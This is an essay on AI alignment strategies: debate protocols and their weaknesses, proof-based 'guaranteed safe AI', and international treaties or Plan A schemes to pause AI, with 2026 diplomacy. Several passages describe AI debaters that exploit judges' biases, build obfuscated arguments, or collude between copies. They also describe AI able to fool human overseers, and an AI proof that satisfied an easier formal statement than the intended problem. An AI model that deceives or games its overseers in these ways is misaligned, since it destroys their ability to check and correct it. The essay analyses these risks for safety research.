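"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which a user asks where to go on holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Even if the user knew nothing about passports, each system had a reason to mention what the other left out.

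The debate proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while an honest opponent has to find only one flaw in it. If lies are harder to defend, the best way to win is to tell the truth, and the judge can be much less capable than the debaters.

Suppose Alice claims to know the total of about a million receipts, and the judge has time to look at only one. Bob says her total is wrong. Alice has to split the pile in half and give a total for each half. If the two don't add up to her original figure, the judge can see the error. If they do, and the original figure is wrong, at least one of the new totals must be wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong total, and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds they are arguing about one receipt, and the judge reads it. If Alice's original total was right, she can give correct totals in every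 round, and the last receipt will match her figure.

Irving and his co-authors stated this advantage in terms of complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them. A judge with limited time and a single adviser can settle questions in the class NP, which have a short piece of evidence that anyone can check, such as a completed sudoku. A judge who watches two perfect debaters can settle every question in PSPACE, a class that theorists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as who would win a long board game if both sides played perfectly. Nobody could read every possible game, but the debaters can play one, and the judge looks at the final position.

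### Arguments that nobody can refute

The result assumes perfect debaters. In the receipts example, Bob has to know which half is wrong, but a real AI system may detect that an argument is false without being able to locate the error.

Beth Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem at OpenAI by having people debate physics questions in front of judges who didn't know the answers. Each time a dishonest debater found a trick that worked, her team changed the rules to stop it. Irving told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that they eventually came across a trick they could not stop. The dishonest debater gave a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, but neither debater knew where. The honest debater could only say that there must be a flaw, and the dishonest one could ask why nobody could point to it. Barnes and Christiano described the problem in 2020.

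Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Bob can quickly discover that she is wrong, because a test like Miller's can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors. But Alice defends her claim by splitting it in two. She says the number has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half, and asks Bob which claim is false. He doesn't know, because nobody has a fast way to factor such numbers. As they keep halving the range, he would have to guess correctly about a thousand times in a row to reach the factor.

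Here the judge could run the test himself and ignore the debate. The danger arises when a long argument is the only evidence available. If the judge then accepts every argument that survives challenge, he will accept some false ones, but if he rejects everything long and complicated, he will throw out most good research.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes Bob's task of finding the flaw. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then has to choose one of his estimates and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point.

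In a simplified version of the example, Alice divides the range into four parts and says that none contains a factor. Bob knows that one does, but not which, so he gives each of her four claims a 75% chance of being true. If the judge multiplies these probabilities, the judge gets about a 32% chance that all four claims are true, so Alice's conclusion does not follow. To defend it, she has to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but she can't do this reliably because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

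With this method, honest debaters can win only with arguments whose conclusions survive small errors in Bob's estimates, a property the three researchers call stability. Suppose Alice is honest and her argument needs a thousand steps, all of them true. If Bob gives each step a 99.9% chance, the chance that they all hold comes to about 37%. Each estimate is off by only a tenth of a percentage point, which nobody could detect, but together the errors are enough to make a correct argument lose. The researchers show that a dishonest Alice can still lose when an argument is not stable, so the protocol errs on the side of safety. But much useful research may consist of long arguments in which every step matters.

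Bob also has to know roughly what Alice knows. In comments on the protocol, Irving explains that the theory gives both debaters the same set of mental shortcuts, which in practice means using the same model or two very similar ones. If Alice were a much stronger model, she could find arguments that Bob couldn't answer. Using two copies of one model solves that problem, but the copies may find it easier to cooperate against the judge.

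A year after publishing the debate protocol, Irving told 80,000 Hours that researchers still had no good answer to obfuscated arguments, and that the problem would affect any method in which AI systems help supervise themselves.

### What the experiments found

The 2018 paper included a small test with pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of each picture. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when two debaters who could see the whole picture took turns choosing the pixels, with one of them arguing for a wrong digit.

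In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, AI models argued for two possible answers to questions about short stories that the judges had not read. Guessing would be right half the time. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after reading a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%.

These are large gains, but the judges in both tests lacked information rather than ability. Anyone who had read the story could have answered, and the debaters could quote passages that the software marked as genuine. In a 2024 study by Google DeepMind researchers, debate helped AI judges who could not see a text that the debaters could, but results were mixed on subjects such as mathematics, where the judges had the whole question and were weaker than the debaters. People who check alignment research will mostly be in the position of those weaker judges.

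Human judges also have habits that a debate may not correct. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) told people that an AI system was usually but not always right, then gave them simple aids for checking its answers, such as arguments for both sides. The aids did not make people more accurate overall, though arguments for both sides did help when the system was wrong. In a second experiment, people searched the internet before deciding and became more confident in the system's answers, including the wrong ones.

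Recchia and colleagues also re-examined earlier studies that had seemed encouraging. They found that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models did not, an advantage that shrinks with each new model. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026*, Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that debate can backfire when debaters exploit the judges' consistent biases.

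Experiments on stronger debaters would be more informative, but current models are poor at debating. Irving told 80,000 Hours that their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours and make hundreds of points. He has also complained that most experiments since Barnes's have been too small to detect obfuscated arguments. The good results so far therefore come from short debates, where obfuscated arguments are least likely to appear.

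### What does a judge need?

In August 2026, Yudkowsky and Irving argued publicly about these questions at ILIAD, an alignment conference in Berkeley. A recording of the 90-minute discussion is on YouTube, and gustaf (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, published a transcript. Early on, Yudkowsky said that aligning a superintelligence was beyond the reach of current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

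In *Cat-Belling Problems*, Yudkowsky describes an exchange with Irving about the judges in debate. He kept asking what would happen if human judges accepted some bad arguments and tended to accept the same ones. Then he asked Irving to imagine judges who flipped coins. Debate would obviously fail with them, so he asked what property real judges must have beyond being statistically unbiased. According to Yudkowsky, Irving said it was a good question and that he might need to get back to him with an answer.

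In 1785, the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how a jury's accuracy depends on its size. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of 101 judges will be right about 98% of the time. But suppose all the judges share the same mistaken belief on one question in five, and are right 60% of the time on the rest, as before. The table shows how often the majority is right.

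| Number of judges | Independent errors only | Same error on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 48% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% |
| 101 | 98% | 78% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 80% |

Adding judges removes their independent errors but not the errors they share, so the majority of a million judges would still be wrong on about a fifth of the questions.

Coins have the opposite fault. A fair coin has no bias towards either side, but a majority of 101 coins is right only half the time. Yudkowsky mentions an old joke about people who estimate the length of the Emperor of China's nose without ever having seen him. If ten million people guess, and their guesses typically differ by a centimetre, the average will be stable to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, but it will reflect only what people imagine.

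A judge's verdicts therefore have to depend on which side is right, which is not quite the same as being unbiased. If independent judges are right even 51% of the time on a question, a majority of about 10,500 of them will be right 98% of the time. If they are right 49% of the time, adding judges makes the majority less likely to be right. So judges have to be right more than half the time on each question that decides the debate, not just on average across questions.

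Researchers can sometimes recover the truth when most people are wrong. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and colleagues asked people whether Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania and how they thought others would answer. Most people wrongly said yes and expected others to agree. Those who knew that the capital was Harrisburg also expected most people to say yes. As a result, fewer people answered "no" than "yes", but more did than people had predicted, which is how the researchers identified "no" as the correct answer. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question, because the majority doesn't always have to be right. But some of the judges still have to know the answer and know that the others don't.

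### Irving's partial answer

Irving had published part of an answer fifteen months before the conference. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), he assumes that judges are wrong on at most a small share of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. Judges who share a bias can meet this condition if the bias rarely makes them wrong, but coins fail it because they are wrong on half of all questions.

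His proposal lets Bob overrule the judge on a limited share of questions, say 1%, and put in whatever answers he likes while Alice argues for a claim. If Alice can still win, her argument would have survived any set of mistakes by the judge of that size. An argument that rests on a single judgement would fail, because Bob would overrule that judgement. Alice would do better with several separate arguments, each sufficient alone, because Bob would have to use his limited overrides against all of them.

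Irving himself points out that the difficulty is in the phrase "share of questions". Judges might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally meet. But the debaters choose which questions to put to them, and training rewards a debater for finding the ones judges get wrong. After enough training, most debates might depend on questions from that 1%.

One reader raised a related objection with an example from computer science. In everyday terms, suppose questions about aligning a superintelligence make up one in a thousand of the questions people judge. Bob could overrule people's judgments on all of them and stay well within his 1%. Alice could then never win an argument on the subject, however good it was. But if Bob had less power, the protocol would not protect against judges who were wrong about the whole subject.

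The reader also asked how to measure the judges' error rate on questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving replied that researchers could sometimes compare ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams who had more time. Otherwise, they might raise the limit until AI systems could no longer make useful progress, then lower it slightly. He admitted that this was not a great option. It is weak because it bases the limit on how much error the work can tolerate rather than on how often the judges are wrong.

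Irving has therefore named a property that judges could have and coins lack, but he has not shown, or claimed to show, that people have it. In his comments, he calls systematic human bias a big issue and adds that people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes, which makes them worse judges of safety research. Other work from his group acknowledges the same gap. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists "good human input" among the conditions for its argument to work, alongside a solution to obfuscated arguments. A 2026 paper by Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, warns that debate has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share the same errors.

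Christiano, another of debate's inventors, is no more confident. According to a November interview (Patel, 2026), he thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence.

### Does every approach need good judges?

One reader of *Cat-Belling Problems* is sceptical of debate but thought Yudkowsky's objection to it was unfair. Even if people did all the alignment research themselves, they would disagree about the results, and somebody would have to decide who was right. A typical member of the public would decide badly then too. The reader concluded that the need for a good judge is a separate problem that no technical method removes, so critics should not count it against debate in particular.

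This reader suggested that the missing property is whatever lets some people tell a good alignment plan from a bad one. It presumably involves patience, intelligence and a habit of looking for ways things could go wrong, but nobody can measure it. Someone with enough of it to work out a sound plan alone over many years might be able to judge a debate about one in weeks.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected to be a much better judge than anyone the companies would choose, but that this would not be enough, because an AI system smart enough to solve alignment would be smart enough to fool him too.

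Every approach needs judges, but some put more pressure on them than others. Even when human researchers are wrong, they are usually trying to be right. An AI debater trained to win searches for whatever persuades the judge, so it will find weaknesses in the judge that an honest colleague would never look for. Debate helps a good judge work faster, but it may also be more likely to mislead a judge who is not quite good enough.

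Yudkowsky argues from history that groups judge arguments badly. Medieval scholars argued at length, he writes, and some of them were right, but their communities could not tell which. Science did better because scientists could settle disputes by experiment. He also cites a recent contest in which Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, offered prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. At the time, the funder usually put even odds on human-level AI by about 2050. By his account, every prize went to essays arguing for longer timelines or lower risks, although he had already published his reasons for thinking 2050 was too late an estimate.

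That date now looks much too late, but this is a weaker example than he suggests. An estimate of even odds by 2050 already included a 50% chance of an earlier date. In his own essay, he also wrongly suspected that models built like GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. And the contest had no trained debaters who could answer each other's points.

Another reader offered mathematics as a counterexample. Mathematicians rarely do experiments, yet they usually agree on which arguments are correct. They have made shared mistakes, such as accepting Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years until Percy Heawood found the error. But such mistakes are unusual, and mathematicians now have a way to make them rarer.

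### Letting a computer check the argument

When a program such as Lean has checked a proof, it doesn't matter how clever or dishonest the author is. People only need to trust the checker and read the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof. AI systems have become very good at writing such proofs.

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed to make AI safe in the same way. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* describes three components:

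1. A world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier, which checks a proof that the system will meet the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Imagine an AI system that controls batteries on an electricity grid. The world model might include how much energy the batteries can store and how fast demand can rise. The specification might require the grid's frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz, the normal legal limits in Britain. The AI system proposes a way to run the batteries and supplies a proof that the frequency stays within these limits for every pattern of demand the model allows. If the proof passes, the system may act.

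For this step, the proposal removes the difficulty that makes debate fail, because a false proof will not pass, however persuasive it is. Nobody has to trust the AI system, understand how it found its method, or judge between competing arguments.

### What the proof does not cover

A proof guarantees that a system is safe only if its model of the world is right. On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a gas power station and a wind farm cut out almost together. The grid's operators kept enough reserve to survive the loss of any one large supplier, but not both at once. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz, and more than a million customers lost power. A safety proof that assumed only one large supplier would fail at a time would have been correct, but it would not have prevented the blackout.

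Verified software has failed in similar ways. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues tested three systems whose designers had proved them correct. All 16 bugs they found came from assumptions outside the proofs, such as a wrong specification or a mistaken belief about how other software would behave. An earlier study of compilers, which translate programs into machine code, found more than 325 bugs. In CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, the errors were only in the unproved parts. Because proof works very well on what it covers, the assumptions and code it leaves out matter more.

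Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, argued in 2024 that people will never get strong proofs about how AI systems behave in the physical world. Proofs are about symbols, and our best models of cells, economies or brains are rough approximations that stay accurate only briefly. Checking that these models match a real situation can take more measurements than anyone could make.

Supporters reply that they don't need a perfect model. A guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm, as in nuclear engineering, and a model can include a range of possibilities where scientists are unsure. Engineers can also watch for signs that conditions are outside that range, then switch to a simpler backup system. On the electricity grid, the backup might disconnect some customers to keep the power on for the rest, which is roughly what happened in 2019.

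This is a good reply when engineers have a backup they know is safe and time to switch to it. It is less convincing for a superintelligence, which might act in ways nobody imagined when building the model, because the monitor can only detect departures that somebody thought to measure.

Writing the specification is harder still. A rule that the frequency must stay within limits is easy to write because engineers already agree on what they want. But suppose we want an AI system not to cause deaths. If we forbid any action that raises anyone's risk of dying, the system can't send an ambulance, because it might hit somebody. If we forbid only actions that raise the expected number of deaths, the system may lock everyone indoors to prevent road accidents. We can add more rules, but we have to think of each bad outcome before the system finds it.

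AI systems have already exploited small mistakes in formal mathematical statements. In late 2025, an AI system called Aristotle proved a formal version of a problem that Paul Erdős had helped to pose. The proof was correct and the checker accepted it, but mathematicians then noticed that the formal version was easier than the original problem. It took an expert to notice this, even though the statement was only a few lines long.

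### Who writes the model?

To apply the old mouse's test, we can compare the original difficulty with the one that remains. Originally, people couldn't judge complicated work done by systems that know more than they do. Once an AI system can supply proofs, people still have to judge the model and specification those proofs rely on. That may be hard for the same reason, depending on who writes the model and specification.

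For an electricity grid, engineers can write both. They have used such models for decades and can compare them with years of measurements, so the remaining problem is ordinary engineering. A model of everything a superintelligence might affect would have to include biology, politics and human psychology, and no group of people could write it. Supporters expect AI systems to write much of it. That would move the difficulty to checking, because people would have to verify a huge, complicated description of the world, produced by systems they don't yet trust, and no simple program could test whether it was true.

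Checking the model might still be easier than judging the AI system directly, because the model stays the same while people inspect it and they can test its predictions one at a time. Two AI systems could debate whether part of the model was wrong, and an experiment could sometimes settle the debate. But the most important parts would describe situations that have never happened, so the judges of those debates would again have only the arguments.

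The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with £59 million for the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The programme's researchers want to build a "gatekeeper", a system that lets an AI's plan go ahead only if it comes with a proof. They chose applications such as electricity grids, telecommunications networks and clinical trials, where people can say fairly precisely what they want and a useful model seems within reach. Nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system acting freely in the world.

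Some supporters think that if proofs made AI safe for narrow uses in power, medicine and secure software, governments might have less reason to accept the risks of a general superintelligence. That would bypass the problem of specifying everything a superintelligence should and shouldn't do, but only if companies and governments then chose not to build one.

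## Do proposals to slow or halt AI have a missing step of their own?

Many people who think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence want governments to stop companies from building one. An international agreement to stop would make solving alignment unnecessary for as long as it lasted. But rival governments would have to limit a technology they want and catch anyone who cheated, so this plan could have a hard step too.

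Both readings of the fable apply here. The American and Chinese presidents might be unwilling to agree to slow AI down, and they might be unable to do it even if they agreed.

### A draft agreement to halt

In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop AI from becoming more capable but let people keep using existing systems.

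The draft would ban developers from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would not need approval.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They would trace sales, require owners to report their chips, look for unusual electricity use and listen to whistleblowers. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would need regular physical access at first, because methods for checking a chip's activity remotely are still at an early stage.

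The coalition would also ban research into better training methods. According to Scher and colleagues, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about two thirds every year. The table shows what would happen to the limits if that trend continued, assuming that 16 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, run at half speed.

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed to match an original run of 10²⁴ | Time on 16 H100s | Rule for a run of that size |
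|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 4 years | Needs approval |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 5 months | Needs approval |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 18 days | Needs approval |
| 5 | 4 × 10²¹ | 6 days | No approval needed |

After five years, anyone with 16 chips could legally do in a week what would have taken four years at the start. Scher and colleagues therefore think limits on chips alone would fail. They would enforce the research ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to break it.

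To hold back countries that refused to join, the coalition would first restrict exports of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. If it found someone working towards superintelligence anyway, it would use diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans, and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it only after alignment researchers have a record of success spanning several years and broadly agree on which methods work.

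Much of this, such as inspecting data centres, needs no new invention. Scher and colleagues think that the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but that progress in AI would weaken it. For example, once a system can do much of the work of AI development, governments would have to control how people use it as well as how they train new systems. Governments may not have long, because OpenAI hopes to have such a system by March 2028.

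### AI 2040: Plan A

The second proposal would slow AI without stopping it. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year story in which the US government makes good decisions and other countries pursue their own interests. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's "linchpin". Neither country would have to trust the other. They would begin with new chips, which only a few companies design and only a few factories make. Each country would send auditors to check that the factories supplied only licensed customers.

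The two governments would then look for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the rest. The plan estimates that governments could locate 98.5% of them. Owners would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side could inspect the other's chips and install devices to monitor what they were doing.

Alexander writes that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that the first devices would cost less than $10 billion. But Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work has not started or is not on track. The American weapons programmes that began with immature technology ran more than 20 months late on average, so two years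 may be optimistic.

Once monitoring works, both countries would raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems matched the best human experts, and use those systems to finish alignment research. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040.

### Chips that stay hidden

The plan allows for the possibility that China might hide some chips and use them to train the most dangerous AI it could. By the plan's calculations, China would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage this way, because the open projects would have far more chips. This is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

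A reader discussing *additional research for plan a*, a follow-up post by one of the plan's authors, quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The median estimate equals 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds them. At half speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 22 minutes.

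The same hidden chips would matter more under a halt than under Plan A, where a covert project has to overtake rivals that keep improving. If everyone else has stopped, it only has to keep going. One reader suggested that governments destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, which might take 10 to 20 years to rebuild. Someone replying on the project's behalf said this was plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but warned that 100,000 hidden chips could then give a country a real advantage.

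Ordinary devices are a smaller worry because nobody could secretly organise enough of them to train a leading model. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* gives the plan's estimate that training one such model on scattered devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers.

Ideas are easier to hide than chips. Plan A would require companies to publish their training methods, so a covert project could read them. To limit this advantage, the plan would discourage new methods and let most progress come from adding chips, which a covert project can't get from published work.

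But if the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, companies could race with ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. Kokotajlo wants the two countries to destroy the new data centres if that happens, so the plan would put Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects that such exposed targets might tempt a government to strike first in a crisis.

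### What inspectors can't see

An inspector can count chips, but governments also have to judge how people use them. In the Plan A story, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while it works. American regulators think this is dangerous and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout at each other until China accepts a ban that applies to both countries.

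The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan it examines has no procedure, short of destroying data centres, for settling disputes about suspected dangerous training runs. A government can detect an enemy missile launch by radar, but if it suspected a rival of starting a dangerous training run, it might have to rely on a panel of experts who disagreed.

One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would gladly adopt a better one. He argued that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be an improvement. That is probably true, but the governments would still need to agree on how to act on the good evidence they had.

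The draft treaty has more trouble here because it relies on the research ban. A researcher can have an idea without using any chips, and neither government could be sure that the other had told all its scientists to stop. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable ways to verify AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices in areas such as weapons. Aaron Scher, who helped write the draft treaty, also contributed to Harack's report, so the two works are not fully independent.

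Both proposals therefore look feasible for large data centres if the monitoring devices work and governments start soon. They look much less secure against new methods that need few chips.

### Will anyone do it?

Friedman thinks the unsolved step is political. He writes that a scenario meant to test a policy "cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which that policy depends". Plan A attracts China by giving its companies access to American methods and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. If the agreement preserved America's lead instead, China would see it as containment. Devices that detect cheating do not change what either side would gain or lose by signing.

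The plan predicts that China will agree because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie. A reader answered that a deal could be good for most Chinese people but bad for the few leaders who would have to sign it. The reply was that these leaders would be in more danger if America built a superintelligence first. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead at only about eight months and doubts that China expects to lose. Someone who helped write the plan conceded that this would seriously weaken the argument, though it would also give the United States more reason to want a deal.

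Whether the missing step takes courage or ability depends on who has to act. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without making others join, somebody else would catch up in perhaps two years. The mouse in Langland's poem likewise expects another cat to replace the first. One government can't hold back AI by itself, however brave, but the United States and China together probably could, at least for a time.

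Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese companies rely heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. If he is right, a pause by the United States alone would gain more than the time China needs to catch up, and the United States would risk less by acting first.

Governments have made verified agreements with their enemies before, so this step is not like building a reactionless drive. Making those agreements last has been harder. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, took effect in 2011 for ten years, with an option to extend for five more. *The Aftermath*, from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the treaty expired in 2026 with no long-term replacement ready.

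Friedman reports that the Plan A team estimates a 48% chance that their agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year and about 80% over 25 years. An agreement might become more stable as governments got used to it, but a halt that has to last for decades depends on the agreement surviving, as well as on two governments being willing to sign it.

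Both teams acknowledge the political problem. Scher and colleagues write that the political will does not exist yet, and suggest starting with smaller measures. Rodriguez and Cox report a 5–20% chance that something like Plan A will happen, while Friedman cites individual authors' estimates of 3–15%. By the standard of this debate, these are conditional plans, because their authors say which step is missing and describe other options if it fails.

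Some of the other work may also help with the missing step, because a government that can't detect cheating has a good reason to refuse any agreement. Better monitoring would remove that reason, but not the other reasons Friedman gives for refusing.

The plan's defenders ask critics to compare it with real alternatives. Alexander asks them to consider what they expect governments to do once a crisis is obvious, and whether that would be better than Plan A. This is a fair way to choose between plans, but even the best available plan can depend on a step that nobody knows how to perform. Friedman offers an alternative that would begin with crisis hotlines, shared tests for specific dangers and limited inspections of civilian data centres. Governments could agree to these more easily, but none would stop a race to build superintelligence.

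### Finishing alignment during the pause

A pause gives researchers time, but somebody still has to solve alignment before the pause can safely end. Under Plan A, AI systems that match top human experts would do most of this research. The participating countries would keep these systems in heavily guarded data centres and monitor their work.

The pause would make such research safer than it is in a race, because the systems would stay at one level of ability and people would have years to examine their work. The work would not become harder to check with every new model. But Plan A does not provide a reliable way to tell sound conceptual research from convincing mistakes.

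Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers could finish alone in ten years. He thinks a billion AI researchers working at 100 times human speed could plausibly do it in a few years, provided they "are in fact aligned" and not deceiving anyone. Critics of the companies' plans say nobody knows how to meet or check that condition.

His team's main reply is that the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Someone defending the plan in discussion added that countries could pause at a lower level of ability if they couldn't control expert-level systems. This is an advantage over a race, because a known failure would cause a delay and not lead directly to disaster. But the option to keep pausing does not help if people wrongly believe that the research has succeeded, and the agreement might collapse in any of the extra years. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe at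 about 15% even if Plan A happens.

Scher and colleagues think a sufficiently cautious developer might succeed by using AI researchers, but they call this approach an irresponsible gamble. Their draft leaves alignment to future researchers without explaining how they will solve it. The draft also can't remove the need to get alignment right the first time it becomes critical.

### Talks and statements in 2026

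In Beijing in May 2026, President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping discussed limits on AI but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, with their disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

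The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a television interview that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Such a rule could prevent some accidents, but it would not limit how capable AI becomes.

None of these measures would count chips or restrict training, but they are small steps towards an agreement, since the draft treaty's staged version also begins with building confidence. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has ranked possible agreements with China by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. Testing models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit"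 on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The two governments have so far worked only on the easier kinds of agreement.

People inside the companies have been more direct about what is missing. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole industry deliberately, and ask the US government to support an international effort to develop them. According to Stan's *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (2026), 1,134 employees of leading AI companies made the request on 28 July. The number later rose to 1,386, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

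The signers ask for work on the hard step rather than assuming it is solved. But they signed as individuals, and they do not promise to slow down if the tools are never developed.

In September, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk all said that AI development needed to slow down. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators offices, badges and laptops to watch its safety practices from inside, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could see some of the conduct that chip monitors would miss. But they could not make a rival company stop, and ABC News lists competition, profit and opposition from Trump among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown.

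If the AI companies keep accelerating because they expect governments to have a way to slow or halt AI in time, they will be following a cat-belling plan. Several of their own chief scientists have signed a statement saying that no such way exists.

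## How can a plan be tested for an unsolved step?

The AI employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* named the missing step themselves, but in most plans someone has to look for it. Inventors, military analysts and safety engineers have developed several ways to do this, and a hypothetical example can show how they differ.

Suppose a town of 20,000 people lies at the mouth of a river. Operators are supposed to close a gate across the river during a storm surge, when wind piles seawater up against the coast. The council is relying on the gate in its plan to spend £30 million on pumps, sirens and a control room, and to let builders put 500 houses on low land behind the gate. Operators have closed the gate every month for ten years, but always in calm water, and nobody has shown that it can close in a surge.

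### Ask what overcomes the obstacle

Water moves through the gap at about 0.5 metres per second in calm weather and would move at about 3 in a surge. The force of moving water grows with the square of its speed, so the gate would have to close against about 36 times as much force. Suppose its motors have no strength to spare.

The council can ask its engineer, as the old mouse did, which step overcomes this obstacle. Yudkowsky adds in *Cat-Belling Problems* that one step is enough in the simplest case, so the council can leave out the pumps and sirens and ask how the motors will push one panel of the gate through water moving at 3 metres per second.

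The engineer might answer that the gate has a backup generator, new software and a well-trained crew. All of these would help a gate that could close, but none reduces the force of the water or makes the motors stronger. She might instead propose panels with shutters that stay open while the gate moves, letting water through and cutting the force to a quarter. That would still leave nine times too much force, but it addresses the unsolved step, and she can test it with a single panel in a laboratory water channel.

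The critic first has to identify a specific problem, such as a 36-fold increase in force, because "the gate seems unreliable" is too vague for the engineer to answer. The critic also has to be willing to hear a good answer. Yudkowsky defends Richard Feynman's habit of checking every perpetual motion machine people brought him, on the grounds that someone who never listens would also miss a real solution.

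Yudkowsky reports no test of whether this question finds more hard steps than an ordinary review would. The question is also of little use to people who don't know what the obstacle is. A council that didn't know how quickly the force grows would probably ask about the generator.

### List what the plan takes for granted

Assumption-based planning is a more systematic search for people who don't yet know where to look. James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army's long-range planning. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, divide it into five steps:

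1. List the assumptions behind the plan that would force big changes to it if they were false.
2. Find those that some plausible event could overturn within the period the plan covers.
3. Choose signposts, which are events or measurements that would show an assumption becoming weaker.
4. Choose shaping actions, which make the assumption more likely to hold.
5. Choose hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

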